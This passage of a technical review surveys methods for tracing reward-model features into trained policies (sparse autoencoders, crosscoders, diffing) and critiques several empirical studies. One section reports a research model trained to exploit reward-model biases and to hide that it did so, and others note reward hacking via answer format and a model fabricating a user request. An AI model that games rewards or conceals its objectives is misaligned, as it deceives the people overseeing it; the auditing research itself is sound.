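$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{new}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}[r] = \sum_i (w_r \cdot d_i)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{new}}[z_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}[z_i]\big) + w_r \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{new}}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}[e]\big).$$

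Multiplying the change in each feature's average activation by its reward weight gives that feature's share of the gain in reward. The remainder is the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Suppose training raised the average score by 2 points, and the average activation of an apology feature with a reward weight of 0.5 rose from 0.4 to 1.6. The apology feature then accounts for 0.6 of the 2 points.

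The method works for any pair of models, but it measures only what happens to the feature in the policy's text, because every activation comes from the reward model. It also depends on the feature keeping its meaning on the new text. Training may have led the policy to use phrases that activate the apology feature without apologising, so the researcher should also count apologies independently. If the activation quadruples but the share of answers with an apology only doubles, the new answers may contain stronger apologies, or the feature may be responding to something else.

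### One dictionary for models with the same base

To measure what happens to a reward-model feature inside the policy, a researcher can train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the reward model, the reference policy and the trained policy. Feature 500, for example, then refers to the same direction in all three models, but its activation on a given text can differ between them.

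But if training rotates the policy's apology direction by 60 degrees, the old feature picks up only half of the signal, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. That may be too little to put the feature among the $k$ largest, and the SAE would then set its activation to zero. The researcher would report the feature as suppressed or absent even though the policy still represents apologies just as strongly. One remedy is to keep training the SAE on the changed model, so that each feature keeps its index while its direction adjusts to the new model.

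In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a frozen SAE keeps working as reinforcement learning changes the model. Their training method uses SAE features to decide which tokens of a solution to credit. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on web text for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then ran the same mathematics and code solutions through the model before and after reinforcement learning. They calculated what share of the 1,000 features most often active before reinforcement learning were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. They also measured the cosine similarity between hidden states and their SAE reconstructions.

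| Text | Model | Reconstruction cosine | Top 1,000 features retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Before training | 0.957 | – |
| Mathematics | After GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics | After GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Before training | 0.952 | – |
| Code | After GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

These figures make it reasonable to reuse an SAE on a policy trained this way, at least for common features. But the top 1,000 features make up only 1.5% of the dictionary, and a feature for apologies is unlikely to be among them when the text consists of mathematical solutions. The measure is also a poor test for amplification, because a feature could double in frequency and stay in the top 1,000, and because it doesn't account for activation strength.

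Any direction that training created shows up as reconstruction error. A cosine of $c$ leaves at least $1 - c^2$ of the squared length of the hidden state unexplained. For mathematics after GRPO, this minimum share rose from about 8% to 13%, a larger change than the two cosines suggest. Zhao and colleagues tested only policies that they had trained with the help of this same SAE, using rewards from automatic answer checking. Their results therefore don't establish whether an SAE remains equally valid in a reward model or in a policy trained on one. Even with a valid dictionary, two models can use a feature differently, as Skywork and Tulu 3 did in *SteerRM*.

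Alternatively, the researcher can pool hidden states from both models and train one SAE on the mixture. The dictionary can then include directions that exist in only one model, and the SAE still computes separate activations for each model. But a concept whose direction has moved far enough takes up two entries, one for each model, so it looks as though training removed one feature and added another. Pooling also requires shared coordinates, so it doesn't work for models with different bases.

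### Crosscoders

A crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction in each model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in what they call a preliminary research note. Both models read the same text $x$, and the encoder combines their hidden states into one set of activations:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{m} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{m} h^{m}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}.$$

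Here $m$ runs over the models, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $d_j^m$ is the direction of feature $j$ in model $m$. The original version minimises

$$\sum_m \big\|h^m(x) - \hat h^m(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x) \sum_m \big\|d_j^m\big\|.$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps the total activation small. A crosscoder feature counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same texts, even if its directions in the two models are unrelated, so the models need no shared coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of hidden states. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to align the tokens first.

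Because both models share the activation $f_j(x)$, any difference between them has to show up in the lengths of the two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the measure

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{new}}\| - \|d_j^{\mathrm{old}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\mathrm{new}}\|, \|d_j^{\mathrm{old}}\|\big)}\right).$$

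$\Delta_j$ is 0 if only the old model uses the feature, 0.5 if both use it equally, and 1 if only the new one does. Features count as shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as specific to one model if it is below 0.1 or above 0.9. These classes leave out most cases of amplification. The feature's vector in the new model is 1.25 times as long as in the old one at 0.6, and five times as long at 0.9. A feature that training made three times as strong has a $\Delta_j$ of 0.83, so it belongs to no class.

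Other studies use different scales. Shi and colleagues divide the new length by the sum of the old and new lengths, which gives 0.75 for the same feature, and *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* uses the logarithm of their ratio, which gives 1.10. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets its cut-offs separately for each run. Counts of "new" features are therefore hard to compare across studies. The lengths also depend on the overall size of the hidden states. Minder and colleagues found larger hidden states in the chat model than in its base model, which pushed the whole distribution of $\Delta_j$ upward. Rescaling both models' hidden states to a common size before training reduces this effect.

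Equal lengths don't prove that both models contribute equally to a feature either. *fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders trained on several layers of one model, the lengths were spread evenly across layers, although on average only one or two layers drove each feature's activation. The same could happen with two models, so a feature might look shared even though its activation comes almost entirely from the reward model. To check, one can encode each model's hidden states separately, as Shi and colleagues do when they compare activations. However, the encoder was trained on the sum of both, so the activations from a single model may be too low.

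A crosscoder can also cover three models. The one in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a small model before training, the same model after training, and the larger teacher model it learned to imitate. The researchers scaled each model's hidden states to the same total variance so that different widths did not matter. The crosscoder explained about as much of the variance in versions of the small model it had not been trained on (0.756 and 0.759) as in the two versions it had been trained on (0.755 and 0.760).

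The same design would suit a reward model, a reference policy and a trained policy, though neither study included a reward model. For each feature, ablating the reward-model direction would measure the feature's effect on the score, and comparing the lengths of the two policy directions would show whether training strengthened the feature.

### When a shared feature looks new

Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can make an existing feature look as if training had created it. This can happen in two ways, and either would lead a researcher to credit reward training with a concept the reference policy already had.

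They call the first complete shrinkage. Consider a text on which a feature really contributes an amount $a$ to one model's hidden state. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution of $u$, this part of the loss is $(a-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is smallest at

$$u = \max\big(0,\; a - \lambda/2\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a contribution of 2 in the trained policy shrinks to 1.6, while a contribution of 0.3 in the reference policy shrinks to zero. The feature therefore gets $\Delta_j = 1$, as if it were new, although the reference policy already had it at 15% of its strength in the trained policy.

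In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A single shared feature adds $f_j\,(\|d_j^{\mathrm{new}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{old}}\|)$ to the L1 penalty. Two features that are active on the same texts, one for each model, add exactly the same total, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

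To detect both errors, they take a feature that appears specific to the new model and find the multiple of it that best fits the old model's hidden states:

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{old}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{new}} - h^{\mathrm{old}}(x)\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^{\mathrm{new}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{old}}(x)}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{new}}\|^2 \sum_x f_j(x)^2}.$$

They divide this by the same quantity for the new model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the old model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, because the missing contribution ends up in the error. Repeating it on the old model's reconstruction detects decoupling, because other features have supplied the contribution. The test uses the new model's direction in the old model, so the two models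 must share coordinates. It would work for a reference policy and the policy trained from it, but not for a Llama reward model and a Qwen policy.

In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 features appeared to be specific to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of texts. This removes the pressure to shorten directions, and a concept split across two features now uses two of the limited number of activations instead of one. The new crosscoder had far fewer features that appeared specific to the chat model, and they showed almost no sign of either error. Features from L1 crosscoders therefore need this check before they are counted as new.

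Features that only one model uses can also be hard to name. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that these features tend to be active on many texts and to respond to several unrelated things.

### Crosscoders for small changes

Reward training may change only a few rarely used features. An ordinary crosscoder can overlook them, because it gains more from reconstructing what both models do all the time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the difference between the two models:

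$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(h^{\mathrm{new}} - h^{\mathrm{old}}\big) - \sum_{j \notin \mathrm{shared}} f_j\,\big(d_j^{\mathrm{new}} - d_j^{\mathrm{old}}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

The new loss excludes the 20% of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so only the other 80% can explain a difference between the models. The shared features get a larger share of the active-feature slots because most of what happens in either model is common to both.

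Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had given a narrow quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. They report that it found features that control the quirk, and that other crosscoder designs found none with comparable effects. The method performed about as well as a simpler one that compares activations without a learned dictionary. Its explained variance was within one or two percentage points of an ordinary crosscoder's.

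A non-shared feature can have a direction in both models, so it isn't necessarily new. If training made an existing apology feature three times as strong, a non-shared feature would still have to represent the difference. Kassem and colleagues also add each feature's direction to the base model's hidden states to test whether the base model already had the capacity for the behaviour.

Dedicated-feature crosscoders fix in advance which features belong to which model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use*, the dictionary has 8,192 features, of which 819 can read and write only the trained model and 819 only the base model. Each reserved feature has a direction for each model, but the design sets the length of one to zero, so the lengths are not evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model. The design also affects how the directions are arranged. About 98% of the nearest neighbours of features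 reserved for the trained model were also reserved for it. For the 819 features of an ordinary crosscoder that leaned most toward the trained model, 16% of nearest neighbours came from the same group, not far above the 10% expected by chance. Some information about tool use remained in the shared features, so the reserved ones don't capture everything that training changed.

### Matching separate dictionaries

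If the reward model and the policy already have their own SAEs, one can pair features by their activations on the same texts. For feature $i$ of the reward model and feature $j$ of the policy, the researcher computes

$$\rho_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_x\big(z_i^{\mathrm{RM}}(x),\, z_j^{\pi}(x)\big)$$

and pairs each reward-model feature with the policy feature that has the highest correlation. If the models divide text into tokens differently, the highest activation in each answer can stand in for the activation at each token. The method needs neither a common base nor a new dictionary.

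Two dictionaries of 65,536 features each form more than four billion pairs, so some pairs will correlate well by chance. The researcher therefore has to confirm the best pairs on new texts. Apologies and refusals may also occur together so often that an apology feature pairs with a refusal feature. Testing on texts edited to contain only an apology or only a refusal would separate the two features.

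Lindsey and colleagues doubt that matching features after training works well in practice, because SAE training involves so much chance. One can measure the effect of chance by training two SAEs on the same model from different random starts and matching their features. If only 60% of features match between those two SAEs, a 55% match between a reward model and a policy is close to the best one could expect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes such a comparison for crosscoders trained from three random starts, counting two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeds 0.7.

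If a reward-model feature has no match among the policy's features, a linear probe can detect whether the policy holds the same information in another form. The probe is a simple model that predicts the reward-model feature's activation from the policy's hidden state. It cannot show that the policy uses this information.

### Did the text change or the network?

Suppose an apology feature is more active in the trained policy than in the reference policy while each writes its own answers. The trained policy may write more apologies, or it may respond more strongly to the same words. Both policies should read both sets of answers to separate these explanations. This invented example gives the average activation in each case.

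| Policy reading the text | Text by the reference policy | Text by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Trained policy | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Write $a_{RT}$ for the activation when policy $R$ reads text by policy $T$, with $o$ for old and $n$ for new. The total change splits into three parts:

$$a_{nn} - a_{oo} = \underbrace{(a_{on} - a_{oo})}_{\text{text}} + \underbrace{(a_{no} - a_{oo})}_{\text{network}} + \underbrace{(a_{nn} - a_{on} - a_{no} + a_{oo})}_{\text{both together}}.$$

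The new text accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 increase, and the changed network for 0.1. The remaining 0.2 appears only when the new policy reads the new text. This could happen if the new policy has become more sensitive to a kind of apology that the old answers rarely contained. Comparing each policy only on its own answers would have made the whole 0.9 look like a change inside the network.

All four cells need the same dictionary and a separate activation for each policy. A shared or pooled SAE provides both directly. The reference policy may also have unusual activations on text it would rarely write, so it helps to include some answers that both policies could plausibly write.

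Kassem and colleagues collect the data for such a table when they train their crosscoder. They have the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the tuned model another 100,000, then run every answer through both models. They use the results to highlight differences, not to split a change into parts. The stability test by Zhao and colleagues compares two networks on identical text, so it covers only one column of the table. Running the reward model on the same text shows whether its own feature is also more active on the new text.

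### What reward models inherit from their base models

Even a well-matched feature in the reward model and the policy may have nothing to do with reward training, because both models may have inherited it from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each reward model scored the words in its vocabulary as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

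The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning. To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, with the same settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

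With another dataset, training on about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others. Two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, had a large gap between them even after more than 630,000 pairs. The gap may have persisted because their developers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

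Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers and did not look for SAE features, so it's unclear whether these preferences correspond to single features. They also did not train policies on the reward models. Their results still matter for matching features between the two models, because if a reward model and a policy both come from Gemma, a feature for relationships may exist in both and influence both before any reward training. Finding that feature in the trained policy is therefore evidence about the reward only if it has become stronger than in the reference policy.

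If the reward model and the policy come from different model families, the reward model may pass on a preference that comes from neither the policy's base model nor the people who compared answers. One could test this by training two copies of the same policy, each with a different reward model, where the reward models differ only in their base model. Any consistent difference between the resulting policies would come from the reward models' base models.

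### Which method answers which question

| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trained policy's text activate the reward model's feature more? | Reward model and its SAE, reading old and new answers | Measures text-level fate only |
| Is the same direction more active after training? | One frozen SAE, if the models share a base | Misses new directions and can mistake a rotated one for a loss |
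| Did training add a direction? | SAE trained on pooled activations, if the models share a base | A moved direction can look like one lost and one new feature |
| Do models with different bases have the same feature? | Crosscoder | Requires aligned text, and equal lengths don't prove equal use |
| Did training make a shared feature stronger? | Crosscoder with BatchTopK, checked for shrinkage and decoupling | Does not measure how often the policy writes the property |
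| Did training change a few rare features? | Delta-Crosscoder or dedicated-feature crosscoder | A separate place in the dictionary doesn't prove that a feature is new |
| Do two existing dictionaries contain the same feature? | Matching by activation on the same texts | Chance in SAE training, and concepts that occur together |
| Did the text change, or the network's response to it? | Both policies reading both sets of answers | Requires one dictionary that is valid for both policies |

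## What has been found in policies after training

Since 2023, researchers have looked for features inside reward-trained policies, mostly in models whose reward came from a word list or a fixed rule. They can tell what earns such a reward without studying a reward model, so these studies provide more evidence about how a known reward changes a policy than about what happens to a reward model's own features.

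### A reward made from a word list

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues ran the earliest experiments on Pythia, a family of small open language models. The grader was a script that looked up each word in VADER, a lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive), and added up the ratings. The researchers used PPO on film reviews to train the models to write text that scored higher.

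They described their subject as reward models learned during RLHF, meaning whatever the tuned policy had learned about its reward. This wording can mislead a reader today, because every activation they analysed came from a policy, and the word-list experiments had no reward network.

In one variant, the reward came from a neural network that classified reviews as positive or not, but the researchers did not examine its internals. They trained two SAEs of different sizes on each of the policy layers that training had changed most, and kept the features that appeared in both. GPT-4 then described the top ten features in each of five layers. In the tuned Pythia-70m, 21 of the 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 in the base model.

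The researchers doubted that 13 of the base model's 50 features represented film opinions specifically. They had shown GPT-4 only film reviews, so a feature for criticism of any kind would have looked like one for film criticism. With so few features, the gap between 13 and 21 could also be due to chance.

In a longer study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the word ratings from tuned models. They trained Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m on the VADER score, then trained SAEs on the five layers that had changed most. They also trained a linear probe to estimate a word's reward from the SAE outputs, using sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" or "awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the reward for "great", and the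 negative of the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as the reward for "awful".

The probes' word rankings correlated only weakly with VADER's, although the two should have been similar if the tuned models had stored the ratings. The rank correlation was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo, and only the first differed reliably from zero. For GPT-Neo, the probe rated "precious" at −0.81, while people had rated it 2.7. The probes got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones, but this was an easier task because the signs of the training labels came from the lexicon. The estimates were closer for words that the tuned model wrote often, as one would expect if a policy learns about a reward only through its own answers.

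The study also used direct preference optimisation to train models, including the larger Gemma-2b, to be either helpful or toxic. Probes distinguished rewarded from unrewarded text with at least 99.8% accuracy. But training may have had little to do with this result, because an untuned model can also represent whether a text is toxic, and Marks and colleagues do not report probing the untuned models.

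The ablations give somewhat better evidence. Removing the features that GPT-4 labeled as relevant to the task lowered the average reward of completions from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. Some of these features evidently help the Pythia models write positive text, although the study did not ablate random features for comparison. The SAEs were trained only on the tuned models, so it is unknown whether reward training strengthened the features or the models already had them.

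### A reward that demanded an answer format

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on pooled hidden states from a base model and all its later checkpoints, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. They applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they had trained on math problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. An answer earned one point if the correct number appeared inside answer tags or a box and zero otherwise, so the reward is known to depend on format.

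The main dictionary had 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time, and covered layer 27 of 28. Du and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints between steps 0 and 600 by measuring each feature's average activation at the last token of the prompt. All checkpoints were given the same prompts, so any difference in activation comes from changes in the network.

Only about ten features changed much. Those that became more active respond to the layout of a worked solution, while features for the things and units named in a problem became less active. Four of them moved in the same direction in separate training runs, two with GRPO and one with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm:

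| Text on which the feature is active | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| Edges of LaTeX formulas | +0.20 | +0.52 | +0.13 |
| Starts of new reasoning steps | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| Things and units in the problem | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

Across the whole dictionary, the algorithms agreed less on how features changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 between them. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the features that grew most also responded to layout.

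The dictionary leaves about 52% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, so training may have caused many changes that the dictionary doesn't capture. The feature names are also less certain than they look, because Du and colleagues based them on the tokens where each feature is active while the model writes its answer, but measured the change just before the answer begins. Increased activity in the feature for new steps, for example, may mean that the trained model is preparing to write a solution laid out in steps.

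The paper also reports that the largest change in any feature grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, and concludes that training mostly changed the late layers. These values cannot be on the same scale as those in the table, where a feature at layer 27 changes by 0.47, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Du and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires the right number in the right format, while lenient accuracy accepts the right number in any format.

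| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the rewarded format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The rewarded format became almost six times as common after training, while lenient accuracy rose by about three points, well within the margin of error. The model had mostly learned to put answers it could already work out into the rewarded format. In one example, the model correctly arrives at 7 both before and after training, but puts the 7 in tags only after training.

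The covariance rule would not have predicted such a lopsided result from these totals. Before training, the covariance with the reward was $0.05 \times (1 - 0.092) \approx 0.045$ for the format and $0.05 \times (1 - 0.275) \approx 0.036$ for getting the right number, so both should have started to rise at similar rates. But the totals do not show how much the answers to a single problem vary. A small model may solve one problem nearly every time and another almost never, whereas it can add or omit the tags on any problem. Using the tags also transfers easily from one problem to the next, as the hard-coded programs in *SimHack* do.

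The last row of the table comes from steering, in which Du and colleagues added the directions of the amplified features to the untrained model's hidden states at layer 27. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The percentages fit a test of 120 problems, which would make that difference two answers. Random directions did not produce the same peak, and at twice the strength the model got nothing right. Du and colleagues write in the abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, but by these figures it recovers all of the gain in strict accuracy.

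Steering shows that strengthening these features is enough to make the model use the rewarded format, but not that the trained model depends on them. Testing that would require removing the same features from the trained model and checking whether the format disappears. Du and colleagues ablated a different set of formatting features, but they report mainly that lenient accuracy hardly changed.

The features that grew represent operators and new steps, which the reward rule never mentions, rather than the answer tags. They may have spread because solutions written out in steps are more often correct, or more often end in a marked answer, just as long answers can spread because they tend to contain worked examples. Even with a reward this simple, the list of amplified features doesn't show what the rule was.

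About 86% of the total amplification occurred in the first 50 of the 600 steps. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the model used the rewarded format in 98.3% of answers, and lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. So arithmetic did improve, but later, and a researcher who examines only the final checkpoint would miss this order.

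Some of the later improvement depends on a group of features related to arithmetic. Removing them lowered the trained model's lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect. But steering the base model by setting these features to a high value recovered only 6 of the 34 points that training had added. The features stay active throughout an answer in the trained model but fade in the base model.

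Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training but right after it. Before training, the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, and on average about 24% of its attempts were correct. This agrees with the reweighting theory, but the choice of problems favors that result, since a model is most likely to start solving problems it could almost solve before.

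Two of the amplified features correlated closely with the reward during training (0.92 and 0.84). This is weak evidence that the reward caused the change, because the reward rose during training and any feature that grew steadily would correlate with it. Adding a few solved examples to the base model's prompt, without any reward, raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% of the trained model without examples. The examples also shifted feature activations, and these shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with those from training.

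In another run, the policy reduced its answers on the training problems to little more than the rewarded property. It wrote only a tagged answer, so average length fell from 205 tokens to 9, and the reward stayed high. On problems outside the training set, the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length, so whether explanations count as suppressed depends on which prompts one samples.

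These findings provide little evidence about learned reward models. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a policy must use the required format to get any reward, whereas a reward model may add half a point for courtesy and subtract a little for length.

### Features behind performance on other tasks

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi and colleagues asked why models trained only on mathematics also get better at other subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 problems, with a reward for a correct final answer and no KL penalty. For comparison, they trained the same two models to imitate full solutions written by a larger model.

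The crosscoders showed few features that were almost exclusive to the reward-trained models. The imitation-trained models had many such features, and lacked counterparts for many of the base models' features. The small change from reward training is notable because no KL penalty limited it. However, the crosscoders used an L1 penalty, which can make shared features look new, and Shi and colleagues do not report the check for that error.

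Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder at each of five points during training and compared the 50 most model-specific features. In the imitation-trained models, these features largely stayed the same. In the reward-trained models, they changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that reward training keeps reorganising features. But if nearly all features are shared about equally, small errors determine which 50 rank highest, and the list would change even if the network did not. The paper also doesn't explain how they matched features between separately trained crosscoders.

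To find the features responsible for better results on other tasks, the researchers collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained model got right. The questions came from five tests, including tests of science and common sense. The researchers kept the features that, in every test, were more active on these questions in the reward-trained model than in the base model. This left 50 features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the larger one.

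Setting these features to zero made the reward-trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. Raising them to a constant high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 55.6% of the failures. The interventions also worked on two tests that Shi and colleagues had not used to select features.

These figures are hard to interpret because of how the questions were chosen. The base model had failed all of them and the reward-trained model had passed all of them, so any disturbance could only raise the base model's score and lower the other's. On PIQA, one of the two extra tests, each question has two options. A model that started guessing at random would fix half its failures, but amplifying the features fixed only 28% and 33%. The 55.6% on SciQ, a science test with four options, is well above guessing. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with random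 features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected features.

The smaller model's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 20.1% before training to 50.5% afterwards, while the larger model's went from 77.6% to 76.1%. The questions have five options, so the smaller model started at about the level of guessing. It may have learned how to handle multiple-choice questions in the first place, just as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to present its answers. The selected features have no descriptions, so one cannot check this. Nor can one connect the features to the reward, which depended only on the final answer.

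### Tool calls and a single feature

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* uses 48 crosscoders of different designs to compare the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by other researchers. They had used reinforcement learning to train that version to call external software tools in a fixed format.

They then strengthened individual features in the trained model at layer 13. Strengthening feature 136 alone raised the share of prompts on which the model called a suitable tool by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder gained 47.5 points with one feature and needed 33 features to reach its best result of 70. Feature 136 is active on the markers that open a tool call and a response, so it seems to detect the template rather than the decision to use a tool.

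The 65 points are the best result among many combinations of features and strengths, each tested on 40 prompts, and the researchers have not repeated it on new prompts. Their scoring is also generous, since a call counts as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt. Before feature 136 is strengthened, the model in their printed example asks the user for more details. Afterward, it makes up a request to split a list of numbers, attributes it to the user, and calls the list-splitting tool, which counts as correct.

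The researchers intervened in the model that had already learned to call tools. This shows that the feature can trigger the behaviour there, but not that strengthening it would give the base model the same skill. The study also does not show how the original reward produced the feature, because the researchers examined only the finished model and its base.

The measurements are also harder to trust because passing the trained model's hidden states through a crosscoder, with no feature changed, raised its success rate from 19% to 50.1% on average. The base model's rate rose from 0% to 6.8%, though it never produced the required format. The researchers suggest that the crosscoder filters out noise and carries some of the skill into the base model. Half the crosscoders' training text was examples of tool use, so reconstruction may also just push any hidden state toward those examples. A crosscoder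 trained only on general text would help distinguish these explanations.

### A model trained to exploit listed biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, or a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. (This is Samuel Marks of Anthropic, not Luke Marks, who led the Pythia work.)

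The training had several stages:

1. A language model wrote documents that presented the biases as established facts, in the form of news reports, paper abstracts and company memos, and the researchers continued the policy's pretraining on them.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on sample answers that exploited 47 of the biases.
3. They used reinforcement learning with a signal that imitated a reward model with those 47 biases and was neutral about the other five.

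One of the 47 biases was a very low score for responses that admitted flaws in the reward might influence a model's behaviour, so the policy also learned to hide what it was doing.

The researchers measured how often the policy exploited each bias in answers where it could apply, such as recipes. Training on the documents changed little, since the rates afterwards were close to those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary chatbot. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the policy exploited the 47 rewarded biases much more often. It also exploited the other five more often, although no stage had rewarded them and the researchers had removed sample answers in which any of the five could have applied.

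The researchers also tested biases that the policy had never encountered in training. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give code blocks higher scores, and asked about a different article. The policy tended to add unnecessary code blocks to its answer. The researchers conclude that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believes reward models score highly.

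A policy can therefore exploit a bias that its reward model does not favour, which could mislead an investigator trying to trace the behaviour back to the reward. The policy in this experiment had learned about the five unrewarded biases from documents, and training on other biases taught it to act on that information. Pretraining data for real chatbots also includes text about reward models, although most of it is far less explicit than the documents in this experiment.

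Even for the 47 rewarded biases, the documents, the sample answers and the reward could each have contributed. The documents had little effect alone, but they may have made the later training work faster or spread further. To isolate the effect of the reward, one could run the same reinforcement learning on a copy of the model that was not trained on the documents or sample answers. A second copy, trained on both but with a reward that neither favors nor penalizes any of the biases, would show how much they appear without being rewarded.

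The researchers then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the policy without telling them how it had been trained. The three teams that had access to the model and its training data succeeded. Some of their members traced the problem to its source through SAE features that were highly active on the documents about biases. The fastest team used SAEs, but Samuel Marks and colleagues found that a simple search by text similarity could have found the same documents. The features helped to locate the information behind a behaviour, but this did not measure whether the reward had strengthened them.

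### The studies against the three links

None of these studies identified a rewarded property by looking inside a reward model. Where the rewarded property is known, it is because the researchers wrote the rule, chose the word list or made up the biases.

| Study | Does the feature affect the score? | Did the policy's text change? | Did the policy's internal features change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, early Pythia experiments | Known for the word list, not examined for the classifier | No count of the rewarded words before and after | More descriptions about films, from separate dictionaries and possibly by chance |
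| Marks and colleagues, learned feedback patterns | Known for the word list, only implicit for preference training | No count of the rewarded words before and after | Ablation lowered the reward in two of three models, but no comparison with the untuned models |
| Du and colleagues | Known for the answer format, not for the layout features | Yes, the format rose from 9.2% to 53.3% | Yes, layout features rose in one shared dictionary |
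| Shi and colleagues | Unknown, since the reward checked only the final answer | Accuracy changed, but nobody counted a named property | Yes, but the features have no names and no random control |
| *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use* | Not tested | The trained model calls tools and the base model does not | Yes, but the best steering result comes from 40 prompts |
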